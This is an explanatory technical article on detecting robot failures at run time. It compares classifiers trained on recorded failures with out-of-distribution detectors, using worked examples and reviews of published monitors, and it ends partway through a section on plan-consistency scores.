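# Detecting unseen robot failures by combining failure classifiers with out-of-distribution detection

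## Known failures, unseen failures and harmless novelty

Robot failure detection means noticing, while a robot is still working, that its attempt at a task has gone wrong or soon will. In one approach, engineers record and label failures, then train a model to recognise them. The model covers the failures in the recordings, but the robot will eventually fail in other ways. Another approach flags any situation unlike those the robot has already handled. It can flag failures that nobody has recorded, but it also flags harmless changes. Some recent monitors run both approaches at the same time.

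In *Robot Introspection with Bayesian Nonparametric Vector Autoregressive Hidden Markov Models*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that snaps two camera parts together. The robot approaches, aligns the parts, inserts one into the other against strong elastic forces and completes the mating. Sometimes the robot had the position of the parts wrong, and sometimes the parts could wedge during insertion. An engineer could collect labelled examples of both failures, but these would not help much if a part had a hairline crack or a cable fell across the fixture.

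### Policies, trajectories and monitors

A robot's policy is the program that chooses its actions from its observations. In current research, it is usually a neural network trained on human demonstrations. One attempt at a task produces a trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions from start to finish. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) writes the trajectory up to step $t$ as $\tau_t = (s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_t)$, where $s$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings and $a$ is an action. A real robot rarely has access to the full state, so it works from camera images and other sensor readings.

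A runtime monitor is a program that tracks the trajectory as it grows and raises an alarm when it detects or predicts a failure. In Agia's notation, it is a function $f(\tau_t) \to \{\text{ok}, \text{failure}\}$ that runs at every step. He counts an alarm at any point in an attempt, so the detection rate is the share of failed attempts with at least one alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of successful attempts with at least one. Either rate is easy to perfect alone, since a monitor that always raises an alarm detects every failure. *ReAP* (2026), a system for robot arms, therefore aims to detect failed attempts as early as possible while limiting false alarms on successful ones.

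A failure classifier is a monitor, trained on labelled attempts, that distinguishes success from failure or one kind of failure from another. A failure is known if its kind appears among the labels, and unseen otherwise.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unfamiliar a situation is, meaning how much it differs from a set of reference data, and compares the score with a threshold. It needs no failure labels. Some robotics papers call it an anomaly detector. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), the score $r_t$ summarises a short window of recent observations and actions, and the detector raises an alarm when $r_t > \lambda$. The threshold $\lambda$ comes from successful runs. Many such systems choose it by conformal prediction, a method that sets thresholds from held-out data.

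### Why the list of failures stays open

Recorded failures are scarce on real hardware. The monitors in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) learned from at most 11 failures of a stove task and 14 of a task with cups. So few examples can hardly cover all the ways a robot can mishandle a stove. More data would help only up to a point. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a wooden tower. The tower can fall in so many ways that most never occur in the training data.

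Agia notes that current general-purpose manipulation policies are sensitive to lighting, an object's shape and position, the wording of an instruction and irrelevant features of the scene. Designers may find the resulting failures difficult or impossible to anticipate.

### What a classifier does with a failure it has no label for

A standard classifier has a fixed set of labels and assigns every input to one of them. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, call this the closed-set nature of deep networks and trace much of it to the final step of the computation, the softmax function. The network produces a score $s_i$ for each label, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

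$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

These probabilities add up to 1 over the known labels, whatever the input.

A classifier for the snap assembly might have the labels success, wedged and misplaced. If a part is cracked but the insertion forces look fairly smooth, the network might give success a score of 4, wedged 0 and misplaced −1. Dividing the exponential of the success score by the sum of all three exponentials gives a success probability of 54.6/(54.6 + 1 + 0.37), or about 98%. This probability only measures how clearly success outscores the other two labels, so it can't show whether any of the three fits the cracked part.

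Bendale and Boult found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs leave all the scores close together, so low confidence is not a reliable sign of an unknown input. In one of their examples, an image classifier that has no label for rocks assigns a picture of rocks to "baseball". Adding a label for "other" does not solve the problem, because nobody can supply training examples of every unknown thing. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) identified a structural cause in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network, a very common type, computes a function made of linear pieces. Far enough out in a given direction, only one piece remains, the gap between the leading score and the others typically keeps growing, and softmax turns the growing gap into near-certainty. Camera images have bounded pixel values and cannot move outward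 for ever, so for a robot this result shows a risk of false confidence but does not prove that it will occur.

Classifier confidence still has some value, but as an OOD score it is too weak to support a safety case by itself. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) reports that correctly classified examples tend to receive a higher top probability than errors and OOD examples do. Bendale and Boult likewise found that rejecting low-confidence outputs helps somewhat.

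The same fault occurs in robots that plan ahead. Seo and colleagues worked with a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of the robot's actions, and a failure classifier that takes those predictions as input. In unfamiliar conditions, the world model still tends to predict something that looks familiar. The classifier then labels a risky situation as safe with high confidence, and this can happen even when the hazard is a known one.

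### Four cases and a count

A system can fail in a familiar situation and succeed in an unfamiliar one. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) made this point for image classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They distinguish the inputs that resemble the training data from the inputs that the model classifies correctly, and observe that the two sets only partly overlap. An OOD detector rejects unfamiliar inputs that the model handles correctly, which makes the system less available, and accepts familiar inputs that the model handles wrongly, which makes the system less safe. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts the same distinction for aircraft that land by camera.

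A robot's situation can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the robot can succeed or fail, which gives four cases. A harmless novelty is an unfamiliar situation in which the robot still succeeds. The table below divides 1,000 invented missions among the four cases. A mission counts as familiar if it resembles a recorded success or a recorded failure.

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | 900 | 40 (known failures) |
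| **Unfamiliar** | 50 (harmless novelties) | 10 (unseen failures) |

A perfect classifier of known failures detects all 40 of them with no false alarms but misses the 10 unseen failures, so its detection rate is 80%. A perfect OOD detector raises an alarm on the 10 unseen failures and the 50 harmless novelties. It misses all 40 known failures because they resemble recorded ones. Its detection rate is therefore 20%, and five of every six alarms are false.

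If either alarm is enough to stop the robot, the pair catches all 50 failures, but the 50 false alarms remain. They occur in 5.3% of the 950 successful missions and make up half of all the alarms an operator would hear. Improving the two parts cannot remove them, because each part in this example already does its own job perfectly. Removing them would require judging whether a particular novelty will harm the task at hand, which neither part does.

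The count is optimistic because it assumes that every unseen failure looks unfamiliar. A failure can be unseen, meaning that no label covers it, and still get a low out-of-distribution score. The cracked camera part, for example, may snap into place with a force trace that matches a good assembly. If 4 of the 10 unseen failures are of this sort, a perfect classifier and detector together catch 46 of the 50 failures and miss those 4.

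### Familiar compared with what

The table depends on the choice of reference data, which differs between published detectors. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, used only expert demonstrations, for tasks such as packing coffee pods and assembling gears. With that reference data, even a successful attempt by the robot can count as unfamiliar if it differs from what the human experts did. The surgical monitor takes its threshold from successful runs. Seo and colleagues used their world model's whole training set, including labelled failures, so their detector treats recorded failures as familiar and the classifier has to recognise them. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, used separate reference sets of successes and failures for a gauge-reading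 robot, and treated data as OOD only if it fit neither set.

A known failure is therefore OOD relative to successes alone, if it looks different from them, but not relative to successes and recorded failures together. If the reference data contain only successes, the 40 known failures are also OOD, and a perfect OOD detector flags 100 missions. It catches all 50 failures and raises 50 false alarms, the same totals as the combined monitor.

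On these idealised numbers, adding the classifier to such a detector provides a diagnosis for 40 of the 100 alarms but no extra detections. When the detector and classifier are imperfect, the classifier should add detections as well. For example, a part that stops just short of snapping in may barely change a general score of unfamiliarity, but a classifier can learn that exact difference from labelled examples. Liu and colleagues similarly write that OOD methods often struggle to capture the pattern of errors and may overlook critical situations. They say supervised methods capture errors more accurately but depend on failures that have already happened, which can be catastrophic in a deployed system.

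The choice of reference data also affects what a reported result means. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) concludes that its method detects unseen failures, and Agia reports that his monitor, Sentinel, detects over 97% of unknown failures. Neither method learns from failures, so every failure is new to it, including common ones that a classifier could easily have learned. These results therefore do not show how well a monitor trained on some kinds of failure detects the kinds left out.

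### Why the effect on the whole robot decides

In their position paper *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out that there is no generally agreed, precise definition of how much a situation must differ from the reference data to count as OOD. Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an image classifier that is right on 93.7% of the original photographs, but on only 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at three successive levels of brightening. Where to draw the line between familiar and unfamiliar images in that series is a matter of choice. Guérin and colleagues therefore propose judging monitors by whether they catch the model's errors, which are unambiguous wherever the correct answers are available.

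Sinha and colleagues extend the argument from the errors of one model to the behaviour of the whole robot. Their main example is a delivery drone whose camera system meets types of object absent from its training data. Failing to detect an unfamiliar breed of bird far away is unlikely to lead to a collision, but failing to detect a nearby tree may well lead to one. Both are errors on unfamiliar input, and an unfamiliarity score computed from the image alone may rate them the same, even though the risk depends on distance, speed and what the drone is about to do. A drone can also tolerate sporadic errors that would make it crash if they persisted for many frames, yet at high speed a single missed detection can leave no room to avoid the obstacle.

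On this view, unfamiliar input matters because of how it affects the task. A monitor should estimate that effect from all the information the robot has, including data from sensors that the learned component does not use. Sinha and colleagues propose this as a research programme, not a working method, and say that monitoring complex systems with reliable fallbacks is broadly understudied.

The argument matters more when a robot takes on a wider range of tasks. *SAFE* (2025), which monitors general-purpose policies that follow written instructions, objects to detectors that treat every departure from past successes as a failure. Such a policy may often receive tasks it has never seen, and many of the resulting departures will be harmless. OOD detection is much easier for a robot that repeats one assembly all day.

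### Naming the failure or flagging the novelty

In 2017, Wu and colleagues preferred teaching a robot to detect anomalies over teaching it to recognise specific failures. They argued that failure modes are infinite and that even a small representative subset takes much work to collect. Causing failures on purpose is difficult and puts the robot at risk. Their monitor learned how sensor readings evolve in normal assemblies and raised an alarm when the likelihood of the current readings fell a set number of standard deviations below the expected value.

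Part of that argument has weakened. Researchers need not stage failures, because experiments produce them anyway. Wu and colleagues themselves had 16 anomalous trials beside 44 normal ones, and Ho and colleagues say more generally that engineers can often collect failure data readily during training. Labelling also takes less work now, since *ReAP* needs only the final outcome of each attempt, not a record of when things began to go wrong. The claim about infinite failure modes still holds, and Ho and colleagues accept that nobody can train a robot to recognise every failure it may meet.

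They reply that OOD detection alone is insufficient because it does not indicate an informative action to take. Seo and colleagues agree that it lets a robot detect its uncertainty but not act on it. In the snap assembly, the robot should back out and try again if a part is wedged, but locate the part again if it is misplaced. An alarm that reports only unfamiliarity gives no basis for choosing between these responses. Wu and colleagues had also wanted to pair anomaly detection with recovery strategies based on additional sensor information, so the disagreement is mostly about where the diagnosis should come from. Sinha and colleagues observe that a robot must always choose an action, and that even a cautious choice can be bad, such as landing a drone on a busy road because its camera seems unreliable.

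## Classifiers trained on recorded failures

Because a failure classifier learns from labelled attempts, the choice of examples largely decides which failures it will recognise.

### From sensor readings to a failure label

Engineers can feed a classifier any data that tends to differ between good and bad attempts, including joint angles and motor forces. *Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection for Unstructured and Uncertain Environments* (Ji, Vuppala and colleagues, 2020) used laser scans and wheel speeds from a small farm robot. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) used camera images from before and after an action, along with a written description of what the robot was supposed to do.

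*SAFE* uses the policy's internal features, the numbers in the last layer of the policy's network before it produces an action. The policy computes these numbers anyway, so the classifier adds less than a millisecond per step. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) notes a drawback: such a monitor works only with that policy and its architecture. A classifier that uses camera recordings can in principle be transferred from one robot to another.

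The output is either a single failure probability or one probability for each label. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy. For one example with the correct label $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to that label. The invented classifier for the snap assembly gave success about 98% and wedged about 2%. If the attempt really was a success, the loss is about 0.02. If the part had wedged, the loss is about 4, and training changes the network so that similar readings produce a higher probability of "wedged". With only two outcomes, where $y$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success and $s$ is the predicted failure probability, the same loss becomes

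$$L = -[\,y \log s + (1-y)\log(1-s)\,]$$

Every term in the total loss comes from a recorded attempt. If nobody has recorded a cracked part, no term depends on how the network labels one. The network may still label a cracked part correctly, for example if the part produces forces like those of a wedged one, but training does not ensure this.

Two practical problems come up in most of these systems. Successes and failures rarely occur in equal numbers, so a network can achieve a low loss by favouring the common outcome. *SAFE* gives the rarer outcome more weight in the loss, while Ji and colleagues repeated examples of failures and dropped some of the normal ones. The other problem is timing. *SAFE* knows only whether each attempt ended in failure, so its loss treats every step of a failed attempt as a failure, including the early steps in which nothing had yet gone wrong. In one version,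 a small network $g$ rates the features $e$ at each step, a function $\sigma$ squeezes the rating into the range from 0 to 1, and the failure score is the running total:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

This version replaces cross-entropy with a simpler loss that raises the total in failed attempts and lowers it in successful ones. A second version uses a network with memory and applies cross-entropy at every step.

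### Where the recorded failures come from

Navasardyan and colleagues group recorded failures by how they arose. Planned failures are mistakes that an operator makes on purpose, usually by steering the robot arm by hand. Their labels are certain, but Pacaud and colleagues describe this kind of manual collection as labour-intensive and typically lacking in diversity. It also leaves out mistakes that nobody thought to stage.

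A program makes synthetic failures by altering successful runs. In a simulator, for example, it can change the robot's actions so that the gripper never closes. Making these examples requires little more than computing time, and the alteration determines the label. However, Navasardyan and colleagues warn that an alteration can leave a visible trace, and that a classifier can score well by learning to recognize that trace. Failures in ordinary work are often less obvious. For example, a peg may stop just short of full insertion, or a gripper may look closed but never touch the object.

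*FailureGen* (2026) generates synthetic failures with a world model, adds them to the classifiers' training data, and tests the classifiers on real recordings. On a drawer task, the added data raised a small vision-language model's accuracy from 84.4% to 97.0%. A larger model that judged whether a vial was correctly in its rack improved only from 49.6% to 54.1%. The added data may have helped so little on the vial task because it depends on precise placement. These scores are for whole tasks and do not separate familiar kinds of failure from new ones.

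Organic failures happen unintentionally while a robot works or a person operates it. They are the most realistic examples, but they accumulate slowly, and Pacaud and colleagues consider it time-consuming and unsafe to run policies just to collect them. Somebody must also label the logs, although the moment a human operator takes over can serve as a label that takes little extra work. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, finds that researchers frequently discard failed runs or label them only coarsely. Logs also reflect the behavior of the policy that produced them and lack failures that have not happened yet.

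### A farm robot in 2020

Ji and colleagues built an early failure classifier for TerraSentia, a 15 kg robot that drives between rows of corn and sorghum, where hanging leaves and weeds often block its sensors. Each laser scan contains 1,080 distance readings, a lot of noisy input for a classifier trained on one season of data. So they used a supervised variational autoencoder, which learns to compress the scan and classify the situation at the same time.

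The network has three parts. An encoder compresses the scan $x_h$ into a latent $z$ of just two numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the scan from them. A classifier predicts the label $y$ from the encoder's output, the wheel speeds and four average distances to nearby objects. One loss trains all three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(x,y)} \Big[ -\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\log p(x_h|z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - \alpha \log q(y|x) \Big]$$

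The reconstruction term, $-\mathbb{E}\log p(x_h|z)$, is large when the decoder rebuilds the scan badly. The $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ term keeps the latents close to a standard bell-shaped distribution $p(z)$. The last term is the earlier cross-entropy, weighted by $\alpha$. The encoder affects all three terms, so training pushes it towards a compression that preserves the overall shape of the scan and helps to distinguish the labels. Ji and colleagues found that a larger $\alpha$ did not necessarily improve classification, and they suggest that a network generalises less well when reconstruction has less weight in its training. After training, one of the two latent numbers tracked the open space ahead of the robot and the other tracked the direction of the crop rows. The robot runs only the encoder and the classifier, without the decoder.

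The classifier chooses between normal driving and three kinds of failure, each with its own response:

| Label | Possible response | Correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Carry on | 98.9% |
| Row collision | Reverse and plan a new path | 82.2% |
| Untraversable obstacle | Call for help | 58.5% |
| Traversable obstacle | Increase motor torque | 88.4% |

The average over the four labels is 82.0%. It was 78.9% when Ji and colleagues trained the autoencoder before the classifier, and 57.9% with a plain network without compression.

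Most of the errors confuse one failure with another, so in this setting the classifier was much better at detecting a failure than at identifying its type. It labelled about 1% of the untraversable obstacles as normal and never did so for the other two failures. But it labelled 21% of the untraversable obstacles as traversable, which would make the robot push harder against something it cannot drive over.

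The test data came from separate runs of the same robot in the same season, with the same four labels, so the test included no new task or kind of failure. Ji and colleagues also limited the labels to problems caused by the surroundings, so a motor fault would have to go under one of those four labels.

### Guardian and the limits of altered recordings

More recent classifiers often start from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. The model has already been trained on vast numbers of images, so it needs fewer robot examples to recognise a drawer or a cup. Pacaud and colleagues trained one such classifier, Guardian, on GuardianFail-36k, a dataset of more than 36,000 successes and failures that they generated from successful runs.

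In simulation, they changed the robot's actions so that the gripper fails to close, misses the object, handles the wrong object, or leaves the right object in the wrong place or state. They could not rerun real recordings, and they judged image-editing models too physically unreliable to fake failures, so they kept the images and changed the instruction. A successful lift of a red block, for example, becomes a failure to lift a blue one. In other examples, they replaced the final image with the starting image, as if the robot had made no progress. They also generated faulty plans, with missing or misordered steps, for instance.

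Guardian generates a short chain of reasoning before its verdict and is trained with a cross-entropy loss on each token. The reasoning raises accuracy on actions from 80% to 83% but increases the time per check from 0.7 to 4.3 seconds on a data-centre processor. That is fast enough for checks between the steps of a task but too slow to catch a slipping object.

Pacaud and colleagues tested Guardian on three sets of real recordings. RoboFail contains failures that people produced by hand, UR5-Fail comes from a robot arm running a learned policy, and RoboVQA covers a mobile robot and humans performing tasks. The table compares Guardian with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model not trained specifically on robot failures.

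| Test set | Guardian, actions | GPT-4o, actions | Guardian, plans | GPT-4o, plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFail | 86% | 80% | 70% | 67% |
| UR5-Fail | 77% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| RoboVQA | 85% | 79% | – | – |

RoboFail has only 30 plans, so the gap between 70% and 67% amounts to a single plan.

These tests changed the robot, the scene and the task, but the kinds of failure stayed largely the same. Pacaud and colleagues based their failure types partly on those published with RoboFail and used their own generator to make the faulty plans in UR5-Fail. The failed actions in UR5-Fail arose naturally, but Pacaud and colleagues sorted them into the same types as the training data.

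Even among known failure types, detection rates vary widely. On the test sets with detailed labels, Guardian caught 76% of failed actions and raised false alarms on 9% of successful ones. It caught 96% of failures where nothing had moved, but only 61% of those where the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. Most of its errors began with a wrong description of the images, so longer reasoning would probably not fix them.

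The mix of training data also affected accuracy. The underlying model scored 75% on RoboVQA before any failure training. Training on simulated failures alone lowered this to 66%, while training on simulated and real examples together raised it to 85%. Specialised training can therefore make a general model worse at judging recordings that differ from its new training examples.

Navasardyan and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources and measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes. Guessing gives 0.50. Guardian scored 0.63, while the best general-purpose model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Every specialised failure detector scored lower than the general model it was built from. On assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts, no model scored above 0.60,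 which suggests that camera-based monitoring may work poorly for a job like the snap assembly. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) likewise reports that two specialised models generalised less well to unfamiliar environments.

Both comparisons change the source of the recordings, and with it the cameras, robots, tasks and probably the mix of failures. They show that accuracy drops outside the training data, but not how much of the drop comes from new kinds of failure.

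### Seen and unseen tasks in SAFE

A classifier that uses a policy's internal features might transfer better, since a failing policy could produce similar features whatever the task. *SAFE* tested this by training on some tasks and holding out others. It reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed attempt receives a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success. Values are in percent, and guessing gives 50. The table shows results for the version that adds up scores over time.

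| Policy and setting | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO simulator | 72.7 | 73.5 |
| π0, LIBERO simulator | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO simulator | 90.1 | 80.4 |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv simulator | 89.5 | 84.8 |
| π0-FAST, real robot arm | 86.8 | 64.2 |

In simulation, the classifier kept most of its accuracy on new tasks, but on the real arm its accuracy fell by 22.6 points. The real-arm experiment covered 13 tasks, such as closing a door and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. Three tasks were unseen, and the scores are averages over five random choices of those three. The classifier still did best on the unseen real tasks, and the next-best method scored 60.3.

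The way the policies failed is a likely explanation. In the LIBERO simulator, π0-FAST mostly failed in one way, with unstable actions that moved the arm into odd positions outside the camera's view. A classifier that had learned this pattern on seven tasks could recognise it on the other three. The real tasks were more varied, and *SAFE* suggests that their failures had no common pattern for the classifier to learn.

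Testing the classifier on unseen failures would require holding out kinds of failure, but the experiment held out tasks. A missed grasp on an unseen task, for example, is not a new kind of failure, and the classifier may have learned from hundreds of them. Some failures on the three unseen real tasks may have been of new kinds, since handling cloth can go wrong in different ways from handling a door, but the published scores do not separate these from familiar failures on new objects.

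*SAFE* also had to correct its simulated results for differences in attempt length. LIBERO stops an attempt as soon as it succeeds but lets a failing one run to the time limit, so a monitor that only counted steps would look perfect. *SAFE* therefore compared all attempts at a task over the length of the shortest one. Any classifier trained on logs faces a similar risk if failed attempts run longer than successful ones.

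### Looking up old failures instead of retraining

Retraining a large model for every newly recorded failure is slow and expensive. *Fail-RAG* (Salvi and Hu, 2026) instead keeps the model fixed and gives it a searchable collection of past cases. The system combines several video frames into one image, and CLIP, a model that gives related images and texts similar vectors, converts that image into a vector of 512 numbers. The system ranks the stored cases by cosine distance from the new vector, $1 - \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. An off-the-shelf vision-language model receives the new image along with the closest cases and their descriptions, then labels each part of the operation as normal, anomalous or unknown and gives a reason.

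Salvi and Hu tested five warehouse and factory operations, three in simulation and two on real robots. The collection held five images for each scenario at each of five frame rates, and the test used three other images. Adding the collection raised the model's accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average. The gains tended to be larger where the stored scenarios had clearly different vectors. They were least reliable for a mobile robot carrying a stack of goods, where the search often returned the wrong case.

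The test images showed the same operations and failure scenarios as the stored ones. The advantage of this design is that after a new failure has happened once, an engineer can add a few images and a description, which the system can use immediately. But the first time a failure occurs, the search still returns the closest stored case, however distant, which may mislead the model. The model is allowed to answer "unknown", but Salvi and Hu did not test whether it does so when the right case is missing.

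### Training on one kind of failure and testing on another

In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier on new kinds of failure. They trained a vision-language model only on mismatches between an instruction and an otherwise competent action, such as turning a block right when the instruction said left. The model was about 90% accurate on new examples of this kind in the same simulator. They then tested it in a different simulator on a dataset with seven kinds of failure, six of which were control errors absent from its training, such as an incomplete grasp or a wrong rotation. The model beat a classifier trained directly on that dataset by 19 percentage points.

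This is encouraging evidence that a classifier can recognise kinds of failure that were not labelled in its training data. When a robot drops an object or picks the wrong one, the final scene does not match the instruction. A model that learns to compare the scene with the instruction could detect many kinds of failure it has not seen before. It would have more trouble detecting a cracked part that looks correctly assembled.

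Other groups could not reproduce this breadth on different data. When Pacaud and colleagues ran the released model on failed and successful actions, it was right 43% of the time on RoboFail, 47% on UR5-Fail and 53% on RoboVQA. Navasardyan and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing. Pacaud and colleagues suspect that the narrow training on mismatches caused the low scores. Further training on their own dataset raised accuracy to 76% on RoboFail, but only to 55% on UR5-Fail and 58% on RoboVQA.

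One of Guardian's training experiments supports the same conclusion. The real recordings in its dataset contain only two kinds of failed action, mismatched instructions and lack of progress. Training on these recordings alone left accuracy on simulated failures unchanged at 65%, while training on simulated failures raised it to 82%. The simulated test included missed grasps and grippers that never closed, which the real recordings lacked, but it also used different images and a different robot.

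In all of these comparisons, the kind of failure changed along with the robot or the simulator, so none of them shows how much accuracy a classifier loses from a new kind of failure alone. To measure that, researchers would have to withhold one kind of failure from training while keeping the robot, cameras and task the same.

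## Scores that measure how unfamiliar a situation is

An OOD detector relies on a score, a single number that should stay low in situations like the reference data and rise in others. Some scores use only the robot's observations, while others use a world model's predictions or the policy's planned actions.

### Reconstruction error and nearest-neighbour distance

One long-established score uses an autoencoder, the kind of compress-and-rebuild network that Ji and colleagues combined with a classifier. Here it learns from successes only. With $E$ for the encoder and $D$ for the decoder, the score is the error in rebuilding the readings $x$:

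$$s(x) = \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$$

The compressed version can hold only a little information, so training preserves the patterns that recur in successful attempts. Inputs without those patterns are usually distorted when they are rebuilt. However, some unfamiliar inputs are easy to rebuild. For example, a nearly flat force signal takes little information to describe, even if it is flat because the robot has dropped the part.

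Nearest-neighbour distance needs no decoder. It keeps the latents $z_i$ of the recorded successes and measures how far the new latent $z$ is from the closest one:

$$s(z) = \min_i \lVert z - z_i \rVert^2$$

The search slows down as the collection grows. A faster version clusters the recordings and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre. Both versions depend on how the latents are arranged. If two images of the same scene under different lamps have distant latents, a new lamp will raise the score.

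### Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, but successful attempts vary more in some directions than in others. When a robot lays a part in a groove, the position along the groove may matter little while the position across it matters a lot. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account by measuring each deviation against the usual variation in that direction. Its squared form is

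$$s(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the reference data and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how pairs of measurements vary together.

Suppose that positions in successful attempts, in millimetres, have a mean of zero, a variance of 4 along the groove, a variance of 0.25 across it and no covariance. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

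The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 mm from the mean. The first is one standard deviation away, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is $2^2/4 = 1$. The second is four standard deviations away, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is $2^2/0.25 = 16$.

The inverse matrix is unreliable when there are few samples and many dimensions. Inverting $\Sigma$ amounts to dividing by the variance in each direction, so errors in the smallest variances have the largest effect. If a small sample gave a variance of 0.01 across the groove instead of 0.25, the score of (0, 2) would rise from 16 to 400. With $n$ samples, the data can vary in at most $n-1$ independent directions. If there are more than $n-1$ dimensions, the estimated variance in the remaining directions is zero and the inverse does not exist.

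Robot observations can easily have this many dimensions. In one real task from *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, each observation contains 6,732 numbers, so a full covariance matrix would have about 22.7 million distinct entries. Neighbouring video frames are also nearly identical, so a thousand frames provide much less information than a thousand independent samples.

The usual remedy is to add a small constant $\lambda$ to the variance in every direction, which replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma + \lambda I$. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) sets $\lambda$ to $10^{-6}$, which is just enough to make the matrix invertible but does not correct a poor estimate of $\Sigma$. In a direction with no measured variance, a deviation of only 0.1 would add $0.01/10^{-6} = 10{,}000$ to the score. A larger constant would reduce this effect but also make the score behave more like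 ordinary distance.

### Density under a flow model

A mean and a covariance describe one oval cloud of data. Successful attempts may form several clouds, for example, if the robot sometimes approaches an object from the left and sometimes from the right. A flow model can represent more complicated shapes by learning a gradual transformation between the data and random noise.

The flow-based score logpZO comes from FAIL-Detect, the monitor in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*. During training, the system blends an observation $O$ from a successful attempt with noise $Z$ from a standard bell-shaped distribution. A network $f$ learns the direction from the observation to the noise:

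$$O_s = O + s(Z - O), \qquad f(O_s, s) \approx Z - O$$

Here $s$ runs from 0 (all observation) to 1 (all noise). At run time, the system takes a single step from the new observation and measures the size of the result:

$$\hat{Z} = O + f(O, 0), \qquad \text{score} = \lVert \hat{Z} \rVert^2$$

The noise has density proportional to $e^{-\lVert Z \rVert^2/2}$, so values of $Z$ far from 0 are unlikely. Suppose, in one dimension, that familiar observations lie near 3. The network has learned to output about −3 there, so the estimate is near 0 and the score is small. At 10, where it wasn't trained, it might output −4. The estimate is then 10 − 4 = 6, and the score is 6² = 36.

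Another flow-based score uses the density of the observation itself. Calculating this density requires adding up how much the flow stretches or squeezes the data along the whole path, which is difficult to estimate in many dimensions. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) also cites earlier findings that flow models can give anomalous images a high density, because they tend to capture correlations between pixels rather than the content of the scene.

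### Prediction error and predicted variance

A world model trained on successes predicts what should happen next if the work is going normally. The model that Ward and colleagues built outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each of the $N$ numbers in the next latent. This gives two scores. The prediction error compares the forecast $\hat{z}$ with the latent $z$ of the observation that actually arrives, and the predicted variance, which they calculate from standard deviations, averages the model's own uncertainty:

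$$e_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} (\hat{z}_j - z_j)^2, \qquad u_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \sigma_j$$

The second score is available before the next observation arrives. The model learns $\sigma$ from a term in its training loss that makes the true outcome likely under the forecast. For one number, leaving out a constant, this term is

$$\log \sigma + \frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Forecast errors make the second part of the loss large if $\sigma$ is too small, while the first part grows if $\sigma$ is too large. The loss is lowest when $\sigma$ matches the typical size of the error, so in normal work $\sigma$ estimates how wrong the forecast will be. Training on successes does not determine the value of $\sigma$ in unfamiliar situations, so only tests can show whether it rises there. Seo and colleagues use a related score, the disagreement among several models.

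### Inconsistency between successive plans

Many current policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so the unused end of each plan covers the same time steps as the start of the next. These overlapping parts usually agree in successful attempts, while a failing policy often keeps changing its plan.

Seligmann and colleagues measure this with a score called action-chunk consistency. If a plan contains $H$ actions and the robot carries out $R$ of them before planning again, $H-R$ actions overlap. For one direction of movement, the score is

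$$c_t = \frac{1}{v_t\,(H-R)} \sum_{i=1}^{H-R} \left| a^{\text{old}}_{R+i} - a^{\text{new}}_{i} \right|$$

where $a$ is a planned gripper position and $v_t$ is the range of positions in the overlapping part of the new plan. A lower limit on $v_t$ keeps the score from exploding when the robot is almost still. The full score averages the three directions of space.

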